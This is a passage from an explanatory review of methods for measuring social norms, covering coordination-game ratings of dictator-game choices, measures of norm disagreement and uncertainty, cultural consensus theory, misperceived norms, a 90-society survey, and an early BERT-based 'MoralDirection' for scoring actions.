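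The payments were small. In Pittsburgh, Krupka and Weber offered a $5 bonus and participants rated five situations. An action in a situation with eleven options had a one in 55 chance of determining the bonus, so a correct match on it was worth about 9 cents on average. In Michigan, with a $10 bonus and six situations, a correct match on such an action was worth about 15 cents.

### Giving and taking

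Krupka and Weber used the method to explain why small changes to the dictator game alter what people do. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing. In a version they call the bully game, each player starts with $5 and the dictator may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions. To end up with $8, the dictator gives $2 in the standard version and takes $3 in the bully game.

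A group of 107 people rated the actions in the standard game, and another 92 rated those in the bully game. None of them played either version. Their average ratings were:

| Dictator ends up with | Standard game (giving) | Bully game (taking) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters judged an equal split the most appropriate choice in both games and keeping everything the least, but they judged the divisions in between less appropriate in the bully game, where the dictator has to take money to reach them. These differences would hold however the four rating categories were spaced numerically, because the bully game never had a larger share of favourable ratings than the standard game, wherever the cut-off for "favourable" was set. Raters agreed less about dictators who gave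 away more than half. In the standard game, 43% rated giving away all $10 very appropriate and 26% rated it very inappropriate.

To connect ratings with choices, Krupka and Weber suppose that people care about both money and appropriateness. The value of an action *a* to the person choosing is

*u*(*a*) = *V*(π(*a*)) + γ*N*(*a*),

where π(*a*) is the money she gets, *V* is what that money is worth to her, *N*(*a*) is the action's average rating, and γ is how much she cares about norms. Someone with a γ of zero always takes the money.

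The ratings imply that more dictators should split equally in the bully game than in the standard game, because every more selfish option is rated further below an equal split there. Dictators who don't split equally should also be more likely to keep everything in the bully game, because leaving the other player $1 to $4 raises the rating less there.

Krupka and Weber tested this on students who had not seen the ratings. Each of 106 dictators took two envelopes into a hallway, divided ten real $1 bills between them in private, and left one in a box for the other player. Excluding the nine who gave away more than half, 17% split the money equally in the standard game (8 of 48) and 37% in the bully game (18 of 49). Among those who kept more than half, 40% kept everything in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. Both predictions were correct. The first also held in an earlier version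 of the paper with fewer dictators, Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2008), where 18% split equally in the standard game and 37% in the bully game.

The same person could behave differently in the two games. Suppose each dollar is worth 1 to her and her only options are to keep $9 or split equally. In the standard game, splitting costs her $4 and raises the rating by 0.87 + 0.64 = 1.51, so she will split only if γ is above 4/1.51, or about 2.65. In the bully game, splitting raises the rating by 1.76, so she will split if γ is above about 2.27. If her γ is 2.35, she keeps $9 in the standard game and splits equally in the bully game.

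Real dictators could also keep all $10, which changes the result. The table gives the value of each option for two people, and the best option in each column is in bold:

| Dictator ends up with | γ = 2.35, standard | γ = 2.35, bully | γ = 2.83, standard | γ = 2.83, bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | **8.12** | **7.89** | **7.74** | 7.45 |
| $9 | 7.50 | 7.05 | 7.19 | 6.65 |
| $5 | 7.04 | 7.19 | 7.46 | **7.63** |

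The first person now keeps everything in both games. Only people with a γ between about 2.73 and 2.99 behave differently in the two games, like the second person, who keeps $10 in one and splits equally in the other.

If everyone valued money in this way, nobody would ever give $1 to $4, because keeping everything or splitting equally would always be better. In fact 46% of dictators in the standard game left the other player with such an amount, as did 28% in the bully game. Krupka and Weber therefore let choices vary at random around what the formula recommends. The probability of an action is

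P(*a*) = exp(βπ(*a*) + γ*N*(*a*)) / Σ exp(βπ(*b*) + γ*N*(*b*)),

where the sum covers all eleven options *b*, and β is the weight on each dollar. The weights that best fit the dictators' choices are β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. Measured in dollars, γ is then 1.858/0.656 = 2.83, the second person's value. Moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one is worth twice that, or $5.66.

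With these weights, the formula gives an equal split a probability of 19% in the standard game and 27% in the bully game. In the experiment, 15% and 33% of all dictators split equally. The formula predicts the direction of the change but less than half its size, even though Krupka and Weber fitted the weights to these same choices.

They also applied the weights to experiments that other researchers had run, which is a harder test. In one, dictators could leave quietly with $10 without the other player learning about the game. Raters considered this far less inappropriate than playing and keeping everything (−0.07 against −0.80), and sharing fell by about half when dictators in the experiment could opt out. In another, dictators with $5 to divide could also take $1 from the other player. This option made giving nothing seem less inappropriate (−0.26, up from −0.75), and dictators became less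 generous. The model predicted the main changes in both experiments but overestimated fairness in the $5 game.

In the standard game, 83% of raters called an equal split very appropriate, but few dictators chose it, so the raters were probably not just forecasting what dictators would do. The ratings predict behaviour only when the desire for money is also taken into account.

### Checking ratings against known norms

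Most people are unfamiliar with the dictator game, so nobody can look up its norms. But travel guides describe how much people are expected to tip in each country, and *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) used such guides to check the coordination game. The participants were 155 students at an American business school, 46 of whom were born abroad. They rated seven possible tips on a $10 lunch, from nothing to 20%, and seven arrival times for a meeting at the library. They did this once to match the ratings of another student at the university, once to match those of someone born in the same country, and finally to give their own opinion without payment.

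Ratings of tips differed in the direction expected from each country's customs. When students had to match a compatriot's answer, the tip that those born abroad considered most appropriate was 2.9 percentage points lower than the one Americans chose. Students from countries where tips are lower than in America raised their answer by 3.1 points when they had to match someone at the university instead. Across all students, the correlation between the tip they chose for their own country and the one in the guides was 0.40.

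Personal opinions differed from the matched ratings, as they should if the game measures something other than personal opinion. Students born abroad preferred a tip about one point lower than the one they thought others at the university would choose. For Americans, the two tips were about the same.

The results for punctuality were much weaker. The correlation with the published norm was only 0.15 and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.064), nor were most of the other comparisons. The standard for comparison was also cruder, because Krupka and colleagues could find out only whether people in each country tend to arrive earlier or later than Americans.

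Even for tipping, the game's results did not match the amounts in the guides. The guides put the American norm at 12%, but American students chose nearly 17% when matching others at the university. This may be partly because the researchers calculated the most appropriate tip by averaging all the tips that a student gave the highest rating. A student from a country where nobody expects a tip might rate all seven amounts as very appropriate. Her average would then be 9.9%, although the norm is zero. The figures are therefore better for comparing countries than for estimating the norm in any one country.

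The payments can hardly have motivated anyone. The researchers drew one of the 165 people they had recruited and paid that person $1 for each match, so a match was worth less than a cent on average. The tipping results still came out as expected, which suggests that they depended mainly on asking people what others would say, and not on the payments.

### Who rates, and for how much

People with a stake in a situation may bend a norm in their own favour. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, the Maastricht replication, compared the ratings of 38 dictators, 38 recipients and 38 people who had not played. The three groups gave similar ratings:

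| Action in the standard game | Dictators | Recipients | People who had not played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everything | −0.86 | −0.84 | −0.81 |
| Giving 20% | −0.39 | −0.35 | −0.44 |
| Splitting equally | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Giving everything | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though modest ones could go undetected in groups this small. In another experiment, which Erkut and colleagues contrast with theirs, people gave their own opinions of what was fair before and after playing. Those who had acted unfairly by their own first answers tended to change those answers to fit what they had done. People seem to find it easier to change their minds about what is fair than to misjudge what others will say, at least when they are paid to predict it.

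Ratings can still depend on the raters' group. Charness and colleagues report that Republicans and Democrats who played the coordination game drew on their own party's norms only if the experimenter had made them think about their party. A researcher who wants the norms of night-bus riders should therefore tell participants to match the ratings of other night-bus riders.

Several teams have run the game with and without payments for matching, and the ratings barely changed. Most used familiar laboratory games such as the dictator game, where people already know what others will say. A 2025 study by Fallucchi and colleagues covered less familiar cases, including drug prices, a lost wallet and a beggar. According to Charness and colleagues, payments modestly improved the answers in these cases, and reduced bias where people had a selfish reason to answer inaccurately.

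The payments could also make the ratings less accurate if people use something other than the norm to match each other's answers. Suppose a survey asks how appropriate it is to say that free expression is "always very appropriate", even when it is racist. Görges and Nosenzo point out that participants might choose "very appropriate" simply because the words are in the question. To test for such effects, Fallucchi and Nosenzo printed smiling and frowning faces of different sizes next to the ratings. The faces made no difference where there was a clear norm. Without one, people chose the rating with the most conspicuous face more often, but a second study did not replicate this.

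Laws are a more natural distraction from the norm. Lane and colleagues asked participants to rate driving speeds just above and just below the legal limit. Participants could have matched each other's answers by calling every legal speed appropriate and every illegal speed inappropriate, but there was little sign that they did. The coordination game also gave results consistent with those from a version of the two-stage procedure that used the same four categories.

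This is a better record than most questionnaires have, but most of the tests used the dictator game, which has unusually clear norms. The distortions that researchers found tended to appear where norms were unclear. Krupka also co-wrote the review in which Charness and colleagues judge her method robust.

### Finding norms that do not exist

A method should also be able to detect when there is no norm. Suppose a survey asks which seat a rider ought to take on an empty bus. Hardly anyone thinks it matters, but people will name a seat if they have to answer. If most name one near the front and correctly guess that others did too, the results will look like evidence of a norm about sitting near the front.

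Aycinena and colleagues use the term "false positive" for a result that indicates a shared normative expectation when every available action is neutral. Charness and colleagues think the two-stage procedure is vulnerable to false positives when researchers ask participants to pick a single action. The procedure may also be prone to false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's own opinion, because participants state their opinion just before they guess other people's.

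The coordination game is less vulnerable because participants rate every action separately. On the empty bus, they could rate every seat very appropriate, and the researcher would see no preference. Görges and Nosenzo observe that equal ratings could mean that no norm applies, but other readings are possible, such as a norm that everyone may sit where they like.

Leaving out the neutral category makes this harder to resolve, because a rater who thinks a choice has no moral significance must still call it appropriate or inappropriate. In a separate study, Aycinena and colleagues added a neutral category to the game. Participants appeared to use it for actions they considered neutral, not as an easy answer to coordinate on. This weakens Krupka and Weber's reason for omitting it.

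Aycinena and colleagues also compared the two procedures with a third, which asks people to predict how others would distribute tokens among the actions. All three identified norms that researchers had confirmed in other ways. The coordination game predicted behaviour best in a model where people care about both norms and money, which is a good reason to choose it if the main aim is to predict behaviour. The two-stage procedure is more useful for researchers who also want to know what people privately think.

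### What the ratings leave out

People might rate an action "very appropriate" whether it is required or merely good to do. Offering a seat to a woman on crutches and offering it to a tired-looking student might both get the top rating, although only the first is a duty. Asking people to rate staying seated as well would help distinguish the two cases, which is one reason to ask about every option.

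Another solution is to use stronger and weaker words. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle ran four studies of how people understand words for norms. Participants consistently ranked "frowned upon" below "unacceptable", and "unacceptable" below "forbidden". Among words for prescriptions, "called for" was weaker than "expected", which was weaker than "required". Malle chose terms with clearly distinct average ratings to build a scale with five levels of prohibition and five of prescription. The scale could record that staying seated near a woman on crutches is unacceptable but staying seated near a tired student is not even frowned upon. With ten levels, though, people in a coordination game would find it much harder to match each other's answers.

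Ratings can also change with who performs the action. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, had a representative sample of 1,153 people in Britain play Krupka and Weber's coordination game to rate the eleven ways of dividing £10 in the dictator game. Half the participants rated decisions made by a person, and the other half rated decisions that a person had delegated to a language model. An equal split got the highest rating in both cases, but divisions that gave the other player £7 or less scored between 0.10 and 0.21 lower when the model had made the decision.

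A survey that asked only for the best action would have found no difference between people and models. The full set of ratings shows one, from which Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people apply different norms to machines that divide money. But raters may have been expressing disapproval of the person who left the decision to a model. The equal split lost 0.20, about as much as any of the selfish divisions, and it is hard to see what a model does wrong by dividing money equally. Researchers could test this explanation by having people rate the act of delegating separately, before anyone knows how the model will divide the money.

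A second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, makes a general dislike of machines a less likely explanation for the first experiment's result. Participants rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Overall, they considered rejection no less appropriate when a model did it on someone's behalf. They found it more acceptable for a person to turn down more than half of the money when a model made the offer, but no more acceptable to turn down a stingy offer.

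## What does a rating show when norms conflict, vary or are misperceived?

Krupka and Weber average everyone's ratings of an action. The average is not very informative when raters are divided, as theirs were about dictators who gave away all $10. Results like this make norms look inconsistent, but people use "inconsistent" to mean several different things.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

A rider may rate staying seated "somewhat inappropriate" on Monday and "very inappropriate" on Thursday. If her view hasn't changed, the difference is measurement error. Such errors mostly cancel out when averaged over many riders, but they make the group look more divided than it is. Suppose riders' ratings have a variance of 2.0, and their answers in two successive weeks correlate at 0.7. About 1.4 of the variance then comes from lasting differences between riders, and 0.6 comes from measurement error.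 A researcher who asks each rider only once cannot separate the two.

Lasting disagreement is a real feature of the group. If 60 riders in 100 always condemn staying seated and 40 never do, asking more careful questions will not produce a single answer.

A rating can also depend on the situation. Laughing out loud, for example, is fine at a party but not in a library. If a survey doesn't specify the situation, raters will imagine different ones.

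Sometimes two rules clash in one case. An elderly woman boards, and the man in the nearest seat has a sleeping child on his lap. Suppose 90% of riders would condemn him for staying seated if his lap were empty, 80% would condemn waking a child for no reason, and 30% condemn him for staying seated with the child asleep. Most riders then let the child's sleep outweigh the rule about elderly passengers, so the 30% is not evidence that the rule is weak. This weighting can't be worked out from the other two figures. Researchers therefore need cases where only one rule applies as well as cases where both do.

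Norms also change over time, as the norm about smoking on buses did. Two surveys taken twenty years apart can give different results and both be accurate, but pooling their answers would make people seem divided when they weren't at either date.

Only a rider's random wavering is an error in itself. Disagreement, conditions, clashes and change are all things a good measurement should report.

### What an average hides

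Here are three imaginary groups of 100 riders, rating the same action on Krupka and Weber's scale:

| | Split | Mildly divided | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate (−1) | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Somewhat inappropriate (−1/3) | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Somewhat appropriate (1/3) | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Very appropriate (1) | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

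The groups have the same mean, but if someone acts this way in front of ten riders from the split group, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them finds the action very inappropriate. In the mildly divided group, none of them does. Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2025) criticise the same reliance on averages in research on behaviour. If people contribute an average of 2 tokens out of 4 to a common fund, everyone may be giving 2, or half may be giving nothing and the other half all 4.

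Reporting the standard deviation helps, but Charness and colleagues warn that it has to be small when the mean is close to either end of the scale. If 95 riders say "very appropriate" and 5 say "very inappropriate", the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.44. That is the largest standard deviation possible at that mean, but at a mean of zero it would indicate fairly mild disagreement. Publishing the share of people who chose each rating is safer.

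In a coordination game, participants try to match one another's answers. If they all knew that 60% of riders condemn an action and 40% approve of it, they should all answer "very inappropriate", and the game would show perfect agreement. Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance* that answers can differ in this game only if people make mistakes or are unsure which view is most common. Such uncertainty is different from disagreement over the norm, and researchers have developed separate methods for measuring the two.

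### Letting people spread their bets

Schmidt (2019), in *Point Beauty Contest*, changed the coordination game so that participants could show how sure they were. The title refers to a contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which people win by picking the faces that others will pick. Schmidt's version works like this:

1. Participants read about an everyday act, such as taking some money from a found wallet before handing it in.
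2. They distribute 100 points among the four ratings, from "very appropriate" to "very inappropriate".
3. The rating with the most points on average wins.
4. If the experimenter draws that question for payment, participants earn €0.10 for each point they put on the winning rating.

At Heidelberg University, 78 people played this version and 80 played the standard one, in which a participant picks a single rating and earns €10 or nothing. The table compares their answers for two of the acts:

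| | Found wallet: share choosing | Found wallet: average points | Keeping excess change: share choosing | Keeping excess change: average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very appropriate | 1% | 6 | 13% | 19 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 5% | 13 | 34% | 28 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 40% | 29 | 40% | 35 |
| Very inappropriate | 54% | 51 | 14% | 17 |

Five questions asked how appropriate an act is, and five asked how common it is. In eight of the ten, both versions put the four answers in the same order. The points were spread more evenly than the single choices, and three of the ten averages differed significantly between the versions. In simulations, 30 participants using points gave as precise an average as 50 making single choices. But the simulations compared each version with its own full results, so they do not show which version comes closer to the norm.

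Participants spread their points unevenly in 91% of decisions and put them all on one rating in 9%. How people allocate their points depends partly on their attitude to risk, so people with the same belief can give different answers. Suppose someone thinks one rating has a 60% chance of winning and another has 40%. If she cares only about her expected earnings, she should put all 100 points on the likelier one. If her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her earnings, she should divide the points 60 to 40, and if it grows with the square root, about 69 to 31. In Schmidt's data, people who had avoided risk in a choice between lotteries put everything on one rating in 3.0% of decisions, compared with 22.4% for the others.

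The points also reflect each rating's chance of winning, not the share of people who agree with it. Someone who is certain that 60% of riders condemn an action should put every point on condemnation. Panizza and colleagues raise this objection to a very similar game. The method is therefore better at measuring uncertainty about a norm than disagreement over it. It does seem to capture something relevant to behaviour, since Charness and colleagues report that in Schmidt's study, which used a later version with simple dictator games, people complied less when the norm was uncertain.

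### Asking for the whole distribution

The behavioural economist Eugen Dimant has used a method that asks about shares directly. As Charness and colleagues describe it, one group plays a game and says what a player should do. A second group allocates 10 points among the possible actions to show how they think those answers are distributed. The second group can do the same for what the players actually did.

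The payment follows a quadratic scoring rule. If a participant gives probability *p*ᵢ to each action *i*, and the true answer turns out to be action *j*, she earns

*Q* = α + 2β*p*ⱼ − βΣ*p*ᵢ².

With α and β both at $0.50, she earns $1 for putting everything on the right action and nothing for putting everything on a wrong one.

The rule rewards honesty. If she really believes that action *i* has probability *q*ᵢ, her expected payment works out as

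α + βΣ*q*ᵢ² − βΣ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it costs her nothing if she reports exactly what she believes. For example, someone who thinks the answers split 60 to 40 between two actions expects to earn 76 cents by reporting that split, and 60 cents by assigning 100 percent to the more likely one.

But she could report an even split, which pays 75 cents whatever the true answer is. A cautious person might give up one cent on average for that certainty, and the researcher would then overestimate how divided she thought the group was. The rule is fully reliable only for people who are indifferent to risk.

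A more basic limit is that the method requires a true answer to compare the guess with. Nobody can check what is really appropriate, so the method measures beliefs about what other people said. It also doesn't show whether people consider any of the actions wrong, because they have to allocate all 10 points regardless.

### Several norms in one game

Even a complete distribution of ratings for each action does not show how the same person rated different actions. Suppose riders rate two ways of treating an elderly passenger: offering her a seat at once, and waiting for her to ask. For each, half the riders say "very appropriate" and half say "very inappropriate". Perhaps half of them think one must offer, while the other half think an unrequested offer is insulting. Or perhaps half accept either action, while the other half accept neither because they think younger riders should leave the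 seats free in the first place. Both possibilities produce the same two distributions, but in the first the riders hold conflicting rules, and in the second some are stricter than others.

This problem arises even in the dictator game, where average ratings are very similar across countries. According to Panizza and colleagues, Erik Kimbrough and his co-authors analysed individual ratings and found five types of belief behind the average. They also found some evidence that the mix of types differed between two cultural settings with similar averages.

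Panizza and colleagues designed a "Norm-Drawing Task" to find such types. Participants draw a line across all possible actions to show how appropriate each one is, with a separate line for every view they think exists. They then estimate how common each view is, and more accurate estimates give them a better chance of winning a prize. Participants reported four to five views on average, both in the dictator game and in a game where money was divided among three people.

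Participants who reported a single norm punished violations more often and more harshly than those who reported several. Panizza and colleagues conclude that pluralism and tolerance go together. Perhaps people who see several norms are less sure which violations deserve punishment, but naturally lenient people may also notice more points of view. The task may also encourage extra answers, since participants given a drawing tool may feel expected to use it more than once. Researchers could check this by asking about an act that almost everyone condemns, such as pushing an elderly woman out of her seat, and seeing whether people draw only one line.

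American politics provides a different check, because the two parties' norms are known to differ. Panizza (2024) reports that, on seven issues that divide Democrats and Republicans, partisans recognised each party's norms and also that views varied within their own party. An editorial, *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, notes that existing methods make respondents name a single norm for each group, and so may overlook divisions within it.

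### Is there one answer key?

Anthropologists often have to learn a community's rules without knowing which informants know them well. In 1986 A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory as a solution. As Gürkan and Suchow explain in *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities*, it estimates the consensus and each person's knowledge together. People who agree more with the consensus are taken to know more, and their answers get more weight in estimating it.

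The simplest version assumes that each question has one culturally right answer out of *L* options. Informant *i* knows it with probability *D*ᵢ, called her competence, and otherwise guesses at random. Two informants are sure to agree if both know the answer. If at least one is guessing, they agree with probability 1/*L*. The expected share of questions on which they agree is therefore

*m*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*.

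For yes-or-no questions, this rearranges to *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = 2*m*ᵢⱼ − 1. Suppose three riders, Anna, Ben and Carla, answer many such questions about who should stand for whom:

| Pair | Share of answers that agree | Product of their competences |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 77% | 0.54 |
| Anna and Carla | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| Ben and Carla | 65% | 0.30 |

The researcher can work out how well each person knows the rules without knowing any of the right answers. Multiplying Anna's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence: 0.54 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. The same method gives 0.6 for Ben and 0.5 for Carla.

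Including lucky guesses, Anna is right 95% of the time, Ben 80% and Carla 75%. Suppose Anna says that a rider with a sprained ankle may stay seated, and the other two say he may not. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in Anna's favour are (0.95/0.05) to (0.80/0.20 × 0.75/0.25), or 19 to 12. Under the theory, her answer therefore has a 61% chance of being right, although a simple vote would have gone against her.

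All this assumes that there is one answer key. Testing that assumption takes at least four informants, because the model will fit almost any pattern of agreement among three. Four informants form six pairs, so four competences have to account for six levels of agreement. Researchers usually run a factor analysis on the whole table of agreements. By convention, they accept a single key if the first factor is at least three times as large as the second and nobody's competence is negative.

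This test can miss real disputes. Suppose a bus carries two equally large and equally competent groups, each with its own answer key, and the keys agree on a share *q* of the questions. The first factor is then *q*/(1 − *q*) times as large as the second. If the keys are unrelated and agree on half the questions, the factors are equally large, and the test correctly rejects a single key. If they agree on 80%, the ratio is 4 and the riders pass the test, although the two groups give opposite answers to one question in five, probably the questions that anyone studying the route would most want to know about.

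Gürkan and Suchow applied an extended version of the theory to 173,331 ratings from a Reddit forum where people score faces for attractiveness. Members are supposed to follow a shared scale, and moderators warn those who rate too high or too low. They left a more relaxed forum out of the model because strict enforcement was their reason for believing that a consensus existed. They therefore assumed a consensus when they used a version of the theory with only one key.

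For social norms, the theory also has the drawback of treating dissent as ignorance. A rider who knows what everyone else thinks about giving up seats, but disagrees, will look incompetent if the survey asks for her own opinion. Researchers can avoid this by asking what people on the route consider right, but the riders might all give the same wrong answer.

### When people are wrong about each other

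In a 1993 study, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found a mistake of this kind among Princeton students. They asked 132 undergraduates how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On a scale from 1 to 11, the students rated themselves at about 5.3 on average and the average student at about 7. The two figures would have been about the same if the students had judged one another correctly.

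Some students may have understated their own comfort to seem responsible, which would make the gap look larger than it was. But the mistaken belief seems to have influenced some students, because when Prentice and Miller followed another group over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, though the women's did not.

A 2020 study in Saudi Arabia by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott went further by correcting the mistake. They recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men said privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in their session had said yes. On average they guessed 63%, but 87% had said yes. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Each man then chose between an online gift card and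 signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs.

| Outcome | Men who did not learn the figure | Men who did |
|---|---|---|
| Signed their wives up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home, three to five months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had been interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |

The share of wives who actually worked outside the home did not differ significantly. Men might also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but Charness and colleagues note that Bursztyn and his co-authors found this unlikely to be a problem.

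Was the norm in Riyadh what the men thought, or what they thought others thought? The change in behaviour is good evidence for Bicchieri's view that people's willingness to act depends on their expectations of others. On Brennan and his co-authors' account, the 87% approval matters too, but it could not amount to a norm until enough men knew about it. The exact wording of the question also matters. The average guess of 63% was too low but still a majority, so asking only whether most men approve would have hidden much of the error.

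People's own opinions and their beliefs about society's opinion can both influence the same decision. In *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, Bašić and Verrina (2020) had people rate the possible actions in four economic games, once by their own opinion and once by society's. The two sets of ratings were correlated but often differed for the same person. About four weeks later, the participants played the games for money, and both sets helped to predict what they did. When other people could see their choices, the social ratings mattered more on average, while the personal ratings mattered as much as they did in private.

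To explain current public behavior, researchers should therefore give priority to what people believe about one another's opinions. People's private opinions are a better guide to what may happen once they learn what others actually think.

### Ninety societies

The disagreements and mistakes discussed so far were within a single group. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) compares norms across 90 societies. Its Global Study of Everyday Norms surveyed 25,422 people about 15 kinds of behaviour, such as crying, flirting and eating, in each of 10 situations, including a funeral, a job interview and a bus. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 resulting scenarios on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate".

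Societies largely agreed on which scenarios were more appropriate, and ratings varied far more between scenarios than between societies. Scenarios that people saw as more common also tended to be rated as more appropriate, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 150 scenarios. This correlation does not show whether people do things because others approve of them or approve of things because others do them.

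Some participants also chose the main problem that a critic would see in each scenario. Kissing in a job interview struck people as vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema as lacking sense. Whether people found something vulgar depended mostly on the behaviour. The situation explained only 9% of the variation in vulgarity, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. A survey that asked whether laughing is appropriate without saying where would therefore miss much of the norm, but it would miss less if it asked about cursing.

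To explain the differences between societies, Eriksson and colleagues asked people about conflicts between rules, such as whether it is worse to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies where people put individuals' welfare and freedom ahead of loyalty, authority and purity scored higher on "individualistic morality". Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Ratings were 0.28 higher on average for each additional point, which implies a difference of about 0.9 between those two countries on a scale that spans five points. High-scoring societies were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but less so about inconsiderate behaviour.

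For 12 of the behaviours, the researchers could compare their results with a survey that the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues had carried out in 2000–2003. These are some of the changes across 22 societies:

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
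| Cursing | +0.09 | 59.1% |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

Most norms had changed little in twenty years. Eriksson and colleagues call the pattern of change highly consistent across societies, citing a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. But with 22 societies as the items, that alpha means the changes in any two societies correlate at only about 0.42 on average. The researchers had predicted that people would become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but overall people became stricter about it. After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others.

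The samples were not representative. At least 55% of the participants were students, and the average age was 27. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), which uses the survey to test language models' estimates, reports that students' average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the full samples in 54 societies. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because students were a large part of those samples.

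The number of ratings behind each society's average for a scenario also varied, from 1 to 217, with a mean of 54. The averages describe what participants themselves found appropriate, so they could not reveal whether people in a society misjudge one another's views, as the men in Riyadh did. Some of the strictest norms may be missing because the researchers left kissing out of the survey in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait, to satisfy local ethics reviewers.

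## How is a moral rating obtained from a language model?

Eriksson and colleagues needed 25,422 people to rate 150 scenarios. A language model can score any described action in seconds. Researchers can compute the score from the numbers the model uses to represent a sentence, train a model to predict people's judgements, or ask a chat model for a rating. The first two methods are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still worth understanding because they involve choices that are easy to overlook when a chat model just answers "2".

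### A direction in BERT

BERT learned by filling in hidden words in text from books (about 800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). It represents text as lists of numbers. A sentence embedding is one such list for a whole sentence, typically hundreds of numbers long. Each embedding can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together.

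Schramowski and colleagues looked for a direction in this space that runs from wrong to right, and called it the MoralDirection. They found it as follows:

1. They chose a set of verbs. The supplement lists 64, although the paper itself gives the number as 54. There are 24 pleasant ones, such as "smile" and "congratulate", 24 harmful ones, such as "murder" and "slander", and 16 others, such as "eat", "travel" and "lie".
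2. They put each verb into ten questions, including "Should I ...?", "Is it okay to ...?", "Is it polite to ...?" and "Is it exemplary to ...?", and averaged the ten embeddings.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out.
4. They scored new phrases by how far along this direction they lie, and divided every score by the size of the most extreme one, so that "kill people" came out at −1.

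In symbols, let *x*ᵥ be the average embedding for verb *v*, and *x̄* the mean over all the verbs. Principal component analysis picks the direction *m*, a list of numbers with length 1, that maximises

Σᵥ ((*x*ᵥ − *x̄*) · *m*)².

The raw score of a phrase with embedding *u* is then (*u* − *x̄*) · *m*.

An invented example with only two numbers per verb shows what this does:

| Verb | First number | Second number |
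|---|---|---|
| Thank | 3 | 1 |
| Hug | 3 | −1 |
| Lie | −2 | 0 |
| Murder | −4 | 0 |

The verbs differ mostly in the first number, which accounts for 38/40 of their total squared distance from the average, or 95% of the variance. The first principal component is therefore the first number alone. Dividing it by 4 gives scores of −1 for "murder", −0.5 for "lie", and 0.75 for "thank" and "hug". Suppose "help old people" lies at (0.5, 4). Its score is only about 0.1, because it differs from the average almost entirely in the second number, which the method discards.

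In BERT, the first component accounted for 25.64% of the variance, about a quarter, though Schramowski and colleagues call this the majority. A better reason to trust the component is that it correlated with people's answers, while the second and third did not (their correlations were 0.03 and −0.01).

The method never used labels for right and wrong, but it depended heavily on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues repeated it with three random samples from the 1,000 most common English verbs. The first component accounted for only 14% to 15% of the variance, and its correlations with people's answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01, compared with 0.78 for the original verbs. A different selection of good and bad verbs gave nearly the same direction as the original. So the direction is stable as long as the verbs have already been selected as good or bad. The original verbs came from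 an earlier study, which had used a language model to sort verbs by whether "Should I ...?" lay closer to "Yes, you should" or to "No, you should not".

The researchers settled much of the scale before they measured any norm. Principal component analysis does not determine which end of a direction is good, so someone has to decide that "congratulate" belongs at the top. Zero is the average of the chosen verbs, so adding twenty more harmful ones would shift it and raise the ratings of most other actions. "Kill people" is fixed at −1, but no action is similarly fixed at +1. The ten questions also mix permission, politeness and excellence, which a survey of norms would normally keep separate.

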